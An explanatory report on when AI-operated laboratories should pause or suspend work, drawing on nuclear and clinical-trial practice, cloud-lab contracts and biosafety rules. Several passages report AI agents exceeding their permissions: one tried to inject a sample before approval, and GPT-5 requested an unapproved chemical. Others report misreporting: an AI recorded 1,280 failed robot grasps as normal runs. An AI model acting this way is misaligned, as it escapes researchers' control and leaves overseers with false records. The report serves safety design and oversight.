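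All work should stop when a hazardous material escapes containment, even if nobody has been near it, because robots from other workflows could spread it and anyone who comes in to service them could be exposed. A spill of something harmless, such as salt water, doesn't need this response. *Safe-SDL* proposes a similar rule for biological laboratories, where contamination above a set level would automatically halt all activities until somebody has dealt with it.

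### Failed safeguards and lost monitoring

A broken safeguard may do no harm for months, because it matters only when something else goes wrong. A laboratory that waits for harm before acting will therefore discover the fault only when it needs the safeguard.

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes that software block further actions and trigger a safe response when it can no longer monitor a hazard, either because safety readings are out of date or because a regular "still running" signal has stopped. The software would do the same if the safety margin, *ρ*, fell below a small positive number, *ε*. The margin covers temperature, the force of the robot's grip or contact, and the distance between a vial and any obstacle. For example, if the temperature margin is the fraction of the limit still unused, then with a limit of 80 °C and an *ε* of 0.05, the software would act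 once the temperature rose above 76 °C, before the reactor reached its limit.

How old a reading can safely be depends on how fast the hazard can grow. If a reactor at 60 °C can warm by at most 2 °C a minute, its true temperature could be as high as 62 °C one minute after the sensor freezes and 80 °C after ten. The maximum acceptable age of a reading is therefore the remaining margin divided by the fastest possible rate of rise, minus the time the equipment needs to stop.

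Two working laboratories treat missing information differently. In *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI* (2026), if the temperature or magnetic field remains unknown, the software pauses the run or declares a fault, and tries to switch off the source that drives the measurement. It keeps the last temperature and field targets for a person to review. Möller and colleagues designed their chemistry robot's software so that an "unknown" status never ends a campaign. They thought wrongly destroying a live experiment was far worse than a late diagnosis.

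Both choices can be right. In Möller and colleagues' case, the software cannot determine whether the experiment is still running. If the temperature and pressure readings are fine, waiting probably causes only a delay, but if the temperature is unknown, waiting may lead to the destruction of the building.

### Actions outside the approved scope

When software refuses an AI agent's forbidden request, the safeguard has worked. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, the software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, all within the first 52 minutes. Most were mundane, such as repeated requests or attempts to queue wells that were already in the queue. Suspending work for each one would have stopped the campaign about once every four minutes during that time.

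Only one of the 12 was an attempt to act without permission. The agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had switched it on, and after the refusal it posted a request for the researcher to review. This incident belongs in the log. Looking for another route to the instrument would have been more worrying, and should go to the safety officer even if the attempt fails.

If an unapproved action reaches the equipment, the workflow should stop even when the result is harmless, because the same gap could let through a more harmful one. The overfilled Ginkgo plate is an example.

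### Repeated faults and shared causes

A fault that comes back after a repair, or that nobody can explain, deserves a stronger response than its effects suggest, because people who don't know the cause can only guess how bad the next occurrence might be.

Möller and colleagues' software automatically restarts a campaign after most unexpected faults, such as a sensor timeout, but requires a person when the same fault happens twice in a row. It treats two faults as the same if the error type and device match. It ignores the wording of the error message, which includes volumes and times that change each time. A successful run clears the count, as does a person taking responsibility for the robot, but restarting the server does not.

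A "twice in a row" rule alone misses a fault that ruins every other run, and it is slow to catch random faults. A fault that affects 10% of runs at random would occur about 11 times on average by the time it occurred twice in a row. So a laboratory should also count how often each fault occurs in a month.

The safety officer then needs to know what else uses the part that failed. A worn gripper affects one robot, whereas an error in the software that checks limits could affect every workflow in the building. Suspending only the workflow where the error was found would leave the others running with the same faulty check. The equipment engineer should keep a list of what each workflow depends on, so that nobody has to compile one during an incident in the middle of the night. If the officer can't rule out a shared cause, the workflows that might share it should stop too.

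### How nuclear plants decide

US nuclear plants have worked under limits of this kind since the late 1960s. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* requires each reactor's licence to include several types:

- A **safety limit** protects the physical barriers that hold in radioactivity. If the reactor exceeds it, the operator must shut the reactor down, find the cause and wait for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to authorize a restart.
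- A **limiting safety system setting** is the point at which automatic protection acts. It has to be early enough to correct the problem before the reactor reaches the safety limit.
- A **limiting condition for operation** is the lowest level of equipment performance that safe operation requires. If the plant falls below it, the operator must shut down or take a remedial action that the licence permits.

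The heated reactor in the earlier examples has a safety limit of 80 °C. The automatic setting might close the feed valve at 70 °C. The limiting conditions might be two working temperature sensors, a working coolant pump and an on-call operator who has confirmed they are on duty. If the pump fails, the run stops even though the temperature is still normal.

Limits at nuclear plants come from a written analysis. In one example from NRC training material, the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the limit is also 1,325. A laboratory's 80 °C limit should have a similar justification. If somebody chose it because it was a round number, the safety officer will struggle to defend it to a PI who is about to lose four days of work.

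Nuclear plants also have duplicate safety equipment, so that one failure doesn't leave them unprotected. An NRC notice explains that a plant that loses a duplicate has a specified time to reach a safe condition. For situations worse than the ordinary rules anticipate, one plant's specifications, published by the NRC, give the operator 8 hours to reach hot shutdown and another 30 to reach cold shutdown, unless a repair makes operation permissible again. A laboratory could similarly give a reactor with one working sensor out of two, say, two hours to finish its current batch, so that a temporary arrangement doesn't become permanent.

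Shutting down can itself be dangerous. An NRC analysis compared the risks of shutting down a plant with degraded safety equipment and letting it run. In both cases, the danger was a loss of feedwater, which the plant needs to carry heat away. In the data used, plants lost feedwater 39 times in 66 years of operation, or about 0.6 times a year, which gives a chance of about 0.5% during a three-day repair. On this measure alone, making the repair with the plant running would be safer if more than one shutdown in 200 caused a loss of feedwater.

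If a safety limit is breached at a fuel reprocessing plant, the rule requires the operator to take the specified corrective action or shut down the affected part of the process, or all of it if necessary, unless that would further reduce the margin of safety. A laboratory could adopt almost the same wording.

The comparison with a nuclear plant is limited, because a plant has operators in the control room all night and its basic process doesn't change from day to day. An AI-operated laboratory may run a procedure that didn't exist yesterday, so its limiting conditions should apply to equipment and materials. That way they cover a new procedure from its first run.

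### How clinical trials decide

Clinical trials have stopping rules, which set out when researchers must suspend dosing for one participant, a group or the whole trial. The rules usually depend on how many participants have bad reactions and how serious the reactions are. For example, researchers might have to suspend dosing for a group after a single reaction that puts somebody in hospital, or after two that are severe but less dangerous. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* covers stopping rules for early trials, as well as precautions to take between treating one participant and the next.

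A participant in a clinical trial corresponds roughly to a run in a laboratory, a group of participants to a workflow, and the whole trial to the laboratory. Trials also separate expected reactions from unexpected ones, because a known side effect has a known range, but a new one might be the start of something much worse. Laboratories should escalate unexplained faults for the same reason.

Many clinical trials have a data monitoring committee. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, a law firm's summary, describes this as an independent body that the trial's sponsor convenes, mainly to recommend whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. The guidance, FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), is a non-binding draft.

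A laboratory could adopt the committee and its middle option. Someone outside the research group could read the accumulated log each month and recommend a change, such as a lower temperature or a person in the room for one step. Minor faults may form a pattern that the people who cleared them one at a time didn't notice.

However, clinical trials accept some bad reactions because the participants have consented and the drug may help people. Laboratories have no comparable reason to accept injuries to their cleaners. Counting incidents, as clinical trials do, suits minor faults and near misses, but anything that could badly hurt someone needs limits like those used in the nuclear industry.

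### What counting can and can't do

Suspending work for every fault is unworkable, and staff would soon stop recording problems as faults. Suppose a laboratory has one minor fault in every 500 runs. At that rate, the GPT-5 project would have had 72 faults in six months if each of its 36,000 mixtures counted as a run. A two-day suspension for each fault would have left the robots idle for 144 of about 180 days.

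A laboratory can instead look for an unusually high number of near misses. Suppose it expects two a week, and they happen independently. The number in a week then follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly *k* is e⁻²2ᵏ/*k*!, and the chance of six or more is about 1.7%. If the laboratory checks every week and suspends work at six or more, it will have about 0.9 false suspensions a year.

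A lower threshold catches real problems sooner but causes more false suspensions:

| Suspend at | False suspensions a year | Average wait if the true rate doubles | Average wait if it triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a week | 7.4 | 1.8 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| 5 in a week | 2.7 | 2.7 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| 6 in a week | 0.9 | 4.7 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 7 in a week | 0.2 | 9 weeks | 2.5 weeks |

A suspension threshold of six looks like a reasonable compromise, although a laboratory would have to tolerate a doubled rate for more than a month on average. A count of four or five could trigger a review, which disrupts work much less than a suspension.

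Near misses are often not independent. One badly made stock solution could cause six in a night, and the formula would then treat a single mistake as a very unlikely run of bad luck. Where the laboratory knows the causes, it should count those rather than the near misses. If all six came from the same solution and the fault was harmless, the laboratory should replace the solution but probably doesn't need to suspend work.

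Small counts are also an unreliable basis for granting full permission. Eide and Holt suggest that a robot earn it after at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, alongside other conditions. At 400 hours, this allows one intervention. A robot whose true rate is exactly 0.25 would have a 26% chance of exceeding the limit, while a robot with four times that rate would have a 9% chance of staying within it. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated their figures.

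### When a pause pays for itself

Comparing costs can help with decisions about equipment and samples. A $20,000 pause that would avert a $2 million loss is worth making when the chance of that loss is above 1%, because 1% of $2 million is $20,000. If the pause would avert the loss only half the time, the chance has to be above 2%.

For example, suppose nine out of ten readings like the 86 °C one come from a faulty sensor, and one in five of the real ones would lead to a $2 million fire. The chance of a fire is then 2%, so the laboratory should pause, even though the PI is probably right that the sensor is faulty.

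The same arithmetic applies to the counting rule. At $20,000 each, 0.9 false suspensions a year cost about $18,000, so the rule pays for itself if it prevents a $2 million loss more than about once in 110 years. An occasional false suspension looks cheap if it costs only $20,000, but a PI who loses months of cell cultures may put the figure much higher.

### Why severe hazards need fixed triggers

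A threshold based on the number of incidents is useless for a hazard that could kill someone the first time. A single release of an infectious organism should be enough to suspend work.

Cost estimates fail because serious accidents are rare, so a laboratory has little data on them. Even after 300 runs without an accident, it can't tell a risk of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. In the example above, the decision changes at a risk of 1%, but a PI who wants to continue can honestly estimate 0.5% and a worried safety officer 2%.

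Even a correct estimate can lead to an unacceptable decision. Suppose continuing a run has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a security guard, and the calculation uses $10 million as the value of a life. The expected loss is $10,000, which is less than the $20,000 cost of a pause, so the laboratory continues. If it made the same decision on 300 nights, the chance of at least one death would be 26%. The guard has not agreed to this risk, and the savings go to somebody else.

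For severe hazards, the PI and the safety officer should therefore fix the trigger in advance. *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI* has a good rule for plans that exceed a numerical bound: "Scientific desirability cannot override a hard limit." The software rejects such a plan before it joins the queue and reports which bound the plan exceeded.

A fixed trigger will sometimes stop a run that would have been fine. If this keeps happening, the PI can use the evidence to propose a different limit the next day, and the officer can consider it when no samples are decomposing.

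### Three incidents on the ladder

Suppose a robot halts because it can't push a plate into a reader. If the plate holds a harmless protein mixture, the operator frees it in the morning and makes a log entry, which is level 1. If the same robot jams three times in a week, the safety officer and the PI should review the jams at level 2, because a misaligned robot may eventually drop something. If the plate holds an infectious culture and tips onto the floor, all autonomous operation stops because hazardous material has left its containment.

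The jam is the same each time, so software that detects only "plate jammed" can't choose the level of response. It also needs data on what was on the plate and where the contents are now.

**A failed temperature sensor during heating.** If the reactor's only temperature sensor fails, nobody knows how hot the reactor is. The software should immediately stop the heater and the reagent feed, leave the cooling and stirring on, and call the operator. The incident is level 3 even if the reactor turns out to have been at a safe temperature.

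If a second, independent sensor still works, the incident is level 2. The current batch can finish within the fixed time, but no new batch should start. If the engineer then finds that a software update froze the reading and that four other reactors received the same update, all five should stop, because the other four readings may be wrong too. If every workflow in the laboratory depends on that software, the incident is level 4.

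A frozen sensor is harder to catch than a dead one because it keeps reporting a believable number. A working sensor's reading usually fluctuates slightly, so an identical value for several minutes while the heater is on full power should count as lost monitoring.

The planning software may request a chemical that isn't on the approved list, as GPT-5 did in the Ginkgo work, and the checking software may reject the request. A rejected request is level 1 if the chemical is fairly harmless. If it is an explosive or a toxin, the safety officer should hear about it that day and ask who gave the planning software its instructions.

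If the robot dispenses the reagent, the approval check has failed, and the workflow stops at level 3. The officer should also find out whether other workflows rely on the same check. A list of approved reagents can also fail because two permitted chemicals can react to make a forbidden one. If a reviewer catches such a plan before it runs, it is a near miss that the list would have allowed, and the officer should grade it by what the mixture could have done.

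### Would strict thresholds discourage reporting?

An operator who knows that a near-miss report could set the PI's work back a week has a reason not to file one. At Texas Tech, some PIs saw even ordinary safety reports as an attempt to build a case against them. If operators stop filing reports, the safety officer loses the information that every step from log entry to suspension depends on.

The counting rule could make this worse. Suppose staff in the earlier example report more conscientiously, and recorded near misses rise from two a week to four. The six-a-week rule would then suspend the laboratory about 11 times a year, even though it is no more dangerous than before, and staff would quickly learn to report less.

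For this reason, the number of voluntary reports should trigger a review at most. Suspensions can depend on what instruments record automatically, such as a breached limit or a dead sensor, and on single events serious enough that most people would want to stop work. The six-a-week rule is safe only for near misses that software detects the same way every week.

*Safe-SDL* urges laboratories to use near-miss reports to improve safety rather than to assign blame. This is difficult, especially when the student reporting the near miss works for the PI whose run will stop. A written rule could protect anyone who reports promptly, even if they made an honest mistake, and treat deleting a log as serious misconduct. Narrow suspensions would also help, because people will report more readily if they expect to lose one workflow for an afternoon rather than the whole laboratory for a month.

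A lack of reports can also be a trigger. If a laboratory normally gets two reports a week, three weeks with none would happen by chance only about 0.25% of the time. The laboratory may have become safer or run fewer experiments, but people have more likely stopped reporting, so the officer should visit and ask.

None of this removes the incentive entirely. The objection is a good reason to limit the number of suspension triggers, but not to eliminate them, since people have little reason to write reports if the laboratory never acts on them.

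### Failures that cross no threshold

Every threshold depends on detecting the event. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit failures, where a device reports an error, from implicit ones, where the device keeps working but its results are no longer valid. Explicit failures soon block later runs, but implicit ones such as calibration drift and contamination can build up unnoticed over many runs.

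*Agon* (2026), which describes an AI system that carries out research, gives an extreme example. In 1,280 attempts, a robot-control program never touched the object it was supposed to handle, yet every attempt was recorded as completing normally. Counting these as clean runs, the 3/*n* calculation would put the failure rate below about 0.23%, when it was actually 100%. Videos from the system's robotics experiments showed grippers closing on empty air, but the AI treated them as normal.

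In a laboratory, the damage can spread into later experiments. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes software for monitoring liquid-handling robots, points out that a silent failure produces corrupted data instead of an error, and the AI then uses that data to choose its next step. *Safe-SDL* recounts a case in which an automated synthesis made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The instrument identified molecules by mass, so it couldn't tell the two apart. The system continued to the next steps and ended up with a complex mixture, and the remedy was to add a second kind of measurement.

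Lowering the thresholds wouldn't have caught that by-product, and it often won't catch drift either. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a study of software agents, describes failures as the sum of many small deviations, each too small to trigger a guard. The faulty component always reported that it was working, and only bad output or an outside check exposed the problem.

Suppose a temperature sensor drifts by 0.1 °C per run, and the software raises an alarm only if the reading jumps by more than 1 °C between runs. The drift never triggers the alarm, but after 100 runs the sensor is wrong by 10 °C, so a reactor that appears to be at a safe 75 °C may be at 85 °C, above its limit. Xu and colleagues distinguish between the condition the software commanded, the condition that occurred and the condition the instrument observed. In this example, the commanded and observed conditions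 are both 75 °C, and only the condition that occurred is dangerous.

Comparing the sensor with a separate thermometer every ten runs would reveal the drift when it reached about 1 °C. Yang and colleagues note that incubator makers commonly recommend calibrating the sensors about once a year. At one run a night, a fault that began just after a calibration could affect more than 360 runs before the next calibration. Laboratories can also include a sample with a known result in each batch, and occasionally introduce a harmless fault to check whether it is detected.

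A failed check should count as an incident that began at the last successful check. If the thermometer comparison shows an error of 3 °C, the safety officer should suspend the workflow, and the PI should treat every result since the previous comparison as suspect, including any that the AI has already used to plan its next experiments.

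## Who can suspend work in remote, commercial and small laboratories?

A safety officer can suspend a colleague's experiment fairly easily when one institution employs them both and owns the robots. In a cloud laboratory, the safety officer and the experimenter may work for different organizations. A very small laboratory may have no safety officer.

### A spill in another company's laboratory

Suppose a university PI is testing which combinations of existing antibiotics best stop a common skin bacterium from growing. The PI has added a gene that makes the bacterium glow so a plate reader can measure its growth. A cloud-laboratory company in another city stores the samples, owns the robots and employs the safety officer and the on-call operator. An AI model run by another firm chooses each night's mixtures and submits them through the PI's account. At 1:15 a.m., a robot tips a plate onto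 the floor, outside its safety cabinet.

| | University | Cloud-laboratory company | AI firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | The strain, the purpose and the results | The room, the robots and the spill | Requests to the model and its answers |
| Stopping the robots | Has to ask, unless the company has given it a control | Can do so directly | Can't |
| Withdrawing the AI's access | Can cancel the model's login | Can block the account | Can switch off the model |
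| Reporting to a regulator | To NIH, if its rules cover the research | To OSHA, if an employee is admitted to hospital | Probably nothing under the rules discussed here |

If a plate spills in a remote laboratory, only the company that runs the laboratory can both see the spill and stop the robots, so its operator should pause the run without asking anyone. Somebody should also block the model's access, because the model can't see the floor and may treat the lost plate as missing data and order it again.

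The operator then needs the PI, who knows things about the bacterium that the company may not, such as which antibiotics the strain resists. A doctor will want to know this if a technician cuts a finger while cleaning up.

The university may have to report an accident that happened in a building it doesn't control. Under the NIH's draft replacement for its Guidelines, a spill like this in an empty room would probably have to be reported only to the university's biosafety committee. If the technician needed treatment aimed at that bacterium, the university would have to notify NIH within 24 hours, which it can do only if the company has told it about the injury.

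### What cloud laboratories publish

Emerald Cloud Lab's *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (2023) gives Emerald sole control over how its cloud laboratory operates. Emerald can suspend a customer immediately upon notice, and can cancel or refuse any experiment for any reason, including a risk to its staff. Customers must describe their samples accurately and make sure their experiments don't endanger anyone. Emerald accepts only material that a biosafety level 2 laboratory may handle.

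During a suspension, queued experiments won't run, but Emerald can let those already under way finish "at Emerald's sole discretion". This is reasonable when stopping halfway would be dangerous. But the suspension clauses don't give the customer any say, so a PI who discovered during an experiment that a sample was more hazardous than expected would have to persuade Emerald to stop.

The terms also allow use of the laboratory "only by a human being", through Emerald's own interfaces. A scientist can probably submit an experiment drafted by an AI model, but a model that submits experiments by itself might need Emerald's written permission. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under the account, even without their knowledge, so a PI who gives a model the login would be responsible for what it orders.

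Emerald Cloud Lab can immediately destroy or return a dangerous sample after notifying the customer. When the agreement ends, the customer must choose whether to have samples returned or destroyed, and Emerald may eventually destroy abandoned samples. These clauses are better suited to stored material than to an unfinished experiment that may spoil overnight.

More companies may be involved than the customer realizes. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *Legal* page, customers must also comply with the policies of Amazon and Wolfram Research, whose services Emerald uses. Emerald's terms let it end the agreement immediately if it loses a partner that supplies its software. A PI should ask what happens to the samples if one of these services fails.

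Ginkgo's cloud laboratory gives customers remote access to more than 70 instruments. According to a Ginkgo Bioworks press release, an AI agent assesses whether a submitted protocol is compatible with the equipment and sets its price. A protocol may be compatible and still produce something dangerous.

Ginkgo doesn't appear to publish separate terms for this service. Ginkgo Bioworks' *General Terms & Conditions* (2025) seems to cover equipment and software at a customer's own site. It requires each party to promptly tell the other about a confirmed loss of the other's data, but that clause doesn't mention spills or injuries. The customer must also cover third-party claims for injuries that its materials cause, but this doesn't help an operator decide whether to stop a robot.

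### What a contract should add

The university and the cloud laboratory should agree on the following before the first run, and the AI firm should accept the parts that affect it:

- **Stopping.** The company's operator can pause any run. The PI or the university's safety officer can also demand a pause, and the company must comply unless stopping would be more dangerous. After a safety suspension, the company's safety officer decides on the restart, but the university can still refuse to let its own experiment continue.
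- **Loss of the AI.** The contract specifies what the equipment does if the model stops responding. Otherwise, an AI firm that closes an account over an unpaid bill could leave a culture warming in an incubator with nothing to choose the next step.
- **Logs.** The company records what the instruments did, the AI firm records what the model requested, and the university records what people approved. All three use the same time zone and keep the records for an agreed period. The company can remove other customers' secrets before sharing its part, but can't withhold the rest.
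- **Contacts.** Each organization provides a phone number that somebody answers at night. A support address that replies in two working days is no use during a spill.
- **Unfinished material.** The PI lists which samples to refrigerate, which to destroy and how long each can wait. If the company can't reach the PI in that time, it follows the list. The contract also specifies who pays.

The AI firm should also have to warn other laboratories about a dangerous fault in its model. A university that discovers the model has confused two units can stop its own run, but only the AI firm knows who else uses the model. The other universities in the Texas Tech programme could stop their explosives work because they had heard about the explosion, but an AI firm's customers may not know about one another.

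### When the experiment itself is the problem

The hazard discussed so far is a robot dropping something it was supposed to hold. A robot could also flawlessly make something that nobody should make. James Zou drew this distinction in his commentary on AutoDNA, which Turner quotes: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Operational safety means running an experiment without accidents, while biosecurity means keeping dangerous biological material away from people who would misuse it.

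Limits on temperature, volume and robot-arm position mostly protect against accidents, and a robot could make a toxin without breaching any of them. Turner recommends controlling who has access and recording who authorized the work, in addition to the screening that Zou wants. He also wants evaluators to test the complete system, including whether the screening catches prohibited experiments. Testing only the model's written answers would miss what it can do when connected to a laboratory.

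Some companies already treat accidents and misuse as separate problems. The *Supply Terms and Conditions* of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, lists biosafety and biosecurity as separate grounds for cancelling an order.

Accidents and suspected misuse need different notification routes. The principal investigator (PI) should be among the first to know about a spill, but in a misuse case the PI or a student may be the suspect. An automatic message to the whole team could alert that person, who might then delete records or take the request to another laboratory. It could also spread the details of a dangerous design.

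An operator who suspects misuse should pause the work and phone one designated security contact. The contact can preserve the logs, secure the material and decide whether to involve the police or the AI firm. If something hazardous might have escaped, the operator still has to warn people to keep out, but doesn't need to explain the suspicion.

The screening software will sometimes be wrong. A vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order a sequence that looks alarming, and a false accusation could damage their career. This is another reason to tell few people at first, and to hear the researcher's explanation once the material is secure.

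In the cloud-laboratory case, each organization may have too little information to recognize misuse on its own. The AI firm might see a strange series of questions, the company an odd list of reagents, and the university a login from someone who left last year. Each of these could look innocent alone, so the organizations' security contacts should have a confidential way to compare them.

US institutions may soon have a suitable person to receive reports of suspected misuse. A federal policy dated 20 July 2026 bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful, with serious consequences for society. FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, reports in its *Washington Update* that institutions receiving federal life sciences funding must set up a review entity and designate a contact for such research.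 The policy mainly covers what scientists propose to do, but an institution could have its contact take reports of suspected misuse as well.

### Laboratories outside the NIH rules

The university in the example must follow the NIH Guidelines if it receives NIH support, as a condition of that support. NIH (2026) describes the current Guidelines as applying to NIH-supported institutions that work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. They don't cover a start-up funded only by private investors or a hobbyists' laboratory funded only by membership fees.

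Under the draft, however, a company with a single NIH grant would have to follow the policy for all its research of the kinds covered, including work that its investors paid for.

If a start-up had hired the cloud laboratory and neither company had NIH money, neither would have to report the same incident to NIH or have a biosafety committee under NIH rules. OSHA's rules would still protect the technician, and the select agent rules would still apply if the organism were on the select agent list, because neither set of rules depends on who funds the research.

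The gain-of-function policy has a similar gap. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* reports that institutions with federal life sciences funding must also monitor some of their research that has no federal funding. The policy seems not to cover a company that receives no federal money.

### NIH's modernization

NIH announced in September 2025 that it would modernize its biosafety rules. It published a draft policy on 19 August 2026 and accepted comments until 19 October. In slides from June, NIH (2026) planned to publish the final policy in the fall, but it appears not to have done so yet. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so the current Guidelines will apply well into 2027 even if NIH finishes this year.

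The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules beyond genetic modification to natural pathogens, toxins and prions. Private laboratories with no NIH funding would still not be covered, though NIH encourages them to follow the policy.

The most useful change for an AI-operated laboratory may be in reporting. At biosafety levels 3 and 4, institutions would have to report potential releases caused by equipment failures even if the backup worked, which would cover some near misses in an empty room. Institutions would also have to post their incident reports on a public website, including reports on lower-risk incidents that don't go to NIH. Publicity would help other laboratories learn from mistakes, but might also discourage people from reporting them.

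The draft partly addresses this worry with a national centre that would collect confidential, voluntary reports of near misses. NIH could not use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment.

Under the draft, the biosafety officer would inspect laboratories, investigate incidents, advise, and report problems. The listed duties do not include a power to stop work. Institutions would need an officer only for research at biosafety level 3 or 4, or with organisms modified to spread a gene through a population. Other institutions would have to assign the officer's duties to "another official", and that section does not prevent the principal investigator from being that official.

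The draft also only partly resolves a problem that Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, raised with Congress in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (2025). She pointed out that the current Guidelines assume a researcher chooses each genetic change, and she wanted NIH to specify when a human biosafety expert reviews AI-generated designs.

Under the draft, if nobody has established the right containment level for a new organism, NIH must determine it before work begins. The biosafety committee or its delegate must also approve any change to a project that could affect the original safety assessment. This implies that planning software can't make such a change and report it afterward. But somebody still has to recognize which changes need approval, and the draft's rules on approval don't require a separate review of AI-generated designs.

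### Will AI create more small laboratories?

Gaps in the rules matter more if AI leads more people to do biological work outside large institutions. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues that this is likely. It also argues that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents.

It observes that laboratory accidents are a persistent and well-documented source of harm, and that AI is increasing both what people can do in biology and how many attempt it. It adds that AI may increase the number of "grey zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who mean no harm but work with dangerous materials at the edges of the safety system.

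Some invented numbers show why the last group matters. Suppose well-run laboratories do 100,000 experiments a year and have one accident in every 10,000, or 10 accidents. AI then doubles the number of experiments, and a tenth of the new total takes place in laboratories with five times the accident rate. The well-run laboratories would have 18 accidents and the others 10, nearly tripling the total to 28. If automation also halved both accident rates, the total would be 14, still more than the original 10.

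Investigators have documented many accidents, including those at Texas Tech and Hawaii, but it is less clear how many inexperienced people AI will bring into laboratories. GovAI says only that the aggregate risk "may" rise. Turner notes that the AutoDNA paper neither establishes that novices can do dangerous biological work nor measures how much such a system would help them. Small laboratories might also send their experiments to a cloud laboratory, where professional staff would handle the hazards.

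GovAI has four priorities for policymakers:

- Require biosafety certification before giving people access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities, and to other risky tools.
- Create a central registry of AI-related biological incidents and near misses.
- Have insurers, grant-makers and investors check biosafety standards.
- Set containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including conditions for halting an experiment for review.

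The last proposal would give laboratories a common starting point for escalation thresholds. The first and third could also reach companies that NIH can't, because a start-up that doesn't want a federal grant probably still wants insurance, investors and a good AI model. But certification should be affordable for small laboratories, which may otherwise turn to models that anyone can download and whose developers can't check who uses them.

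### Too few officers for the nights

Even institutions with biosafety staff may struggle to cover nights. Tran (2025), in *Trends in Demographics Among Biosafety Professionals*, analysed five surveys of US biosafety professionals between 2013 and 2024, with 2,437 responses in total.

| | 2013 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Works in a one-person biosafety team | 30% | 18% (2024) |
| Works in a five-person team | 21% | 37% (2024) |
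| Spends no more than a quarter of their time on biosafety | 25% | 39% (2023) |
| Spends more than three quarters of their time on biosafety | 42% | 34% (2023) |
| Has more than 15 years' experience | 33% | 43% (2024) |
| Is aged 60 or over | 11% | 21% (2024) |

Biosafety teams have grown, but more of their members also have other work. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-hour week on biosafety gives it ten hours, while a laboratory that runs around the clock operates for 168 hours a week.

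The 18% figure also probably understates how many institutions depend on one person, because a five-person team can send in five responses. If every professional were equally likely to answer, about 42% of teams would have only one member. If each institution sent one response, the share would be 18%. The true share is probably between the two, and a one-person team cannot provide an officer every night without outside help.

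The respondents were affiliates of a professional association or contacts for biosafety committees. The surveys would therefore mostly have missed laboratories with no biosafety staff, which concern GovAI most. The surveys also didn't measure accidents, so they can't show whether larger teams make laboratories safer.

### Should every laboratory have to appoint an officer?

The best reason to require a safety officer is that the founder of a very small company may be the PI, the on-call operator and the person who most needs a result before the money runs out. In that case, nobody but the officer has both the authority and the incentive to stop a run.

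Tran found that biosafety professionals earned an average of $127,350 in 2024. A start-up with three employees might have to choose between a full-time officer and another scientist. If its robots only mix harmless dyes, the officer would have little to do. A biosafety committee would suit the company even less, because the NIH draft requires at least five members, more than the company employs.

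Appointing a safety officer doesn't guarantee good oversight either. The University of Hawaii's safety office missed the tank that exploded. If a company appoints someone only to satisfy a rule, that person may do little more than sign off once a year and may not be available at night.

A sensible compromise is to require every AI-operated laboratory to name someone other than the PI who can stop the work and whom the operator can reach whenever the robots are running. If the materials are harmless, this person could be a scientist from the company next door. Work with pathogens, explosives or highly toxic chemicals should require a qualified safety officer, however small the laboratory.

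Small laboratories could share that officer. A quarter of the average salary is about $32,000, plus benefits and night cover, which a start-up could afford much more easily. Suppose 20 laboratories share one on-call officer and each needs two hours of help once a month. The officer would be busy for 40 of the month's roughly 720 hours, so about 6% of new calls would come while the officer was busy. A deputy could take most of those calls. The estimate fails if one bad update to software they all use stops all 20 laboratories on the same night, so they would need a plan for that too.

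The law limits which safety roles laboratories can share. Institutions can't share a responsible official for select agents. OSHA defines a chemical hygiene officer as an employee, so a company that hires an outside adviser may still have to designate one of its own staff. Biosafety committees are easier to share, and the NIH draft includes a question about whether an outside organization administers an institution's committee. But a shared committee that meets once a month can't replace someone who can be reached by phone.

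A contracted officer based far from the laboratory may never have seen it at night, and may not know, for example, that its back door sticks or that its freezer alarm goes off whenever it rains. The officer should visit before the first unattended run and again after any major change. Someone who lives nearby should also be able to go in while on the phone with the officer.

A company that pays a contracted officer can also replace the officer for stopping too many runs. The contract should therefore give the officer a fixed term and require the company to tell its insurer if it dismisses the officer early. The insurer has good reason to ask why, since it may have to pay for a fire.
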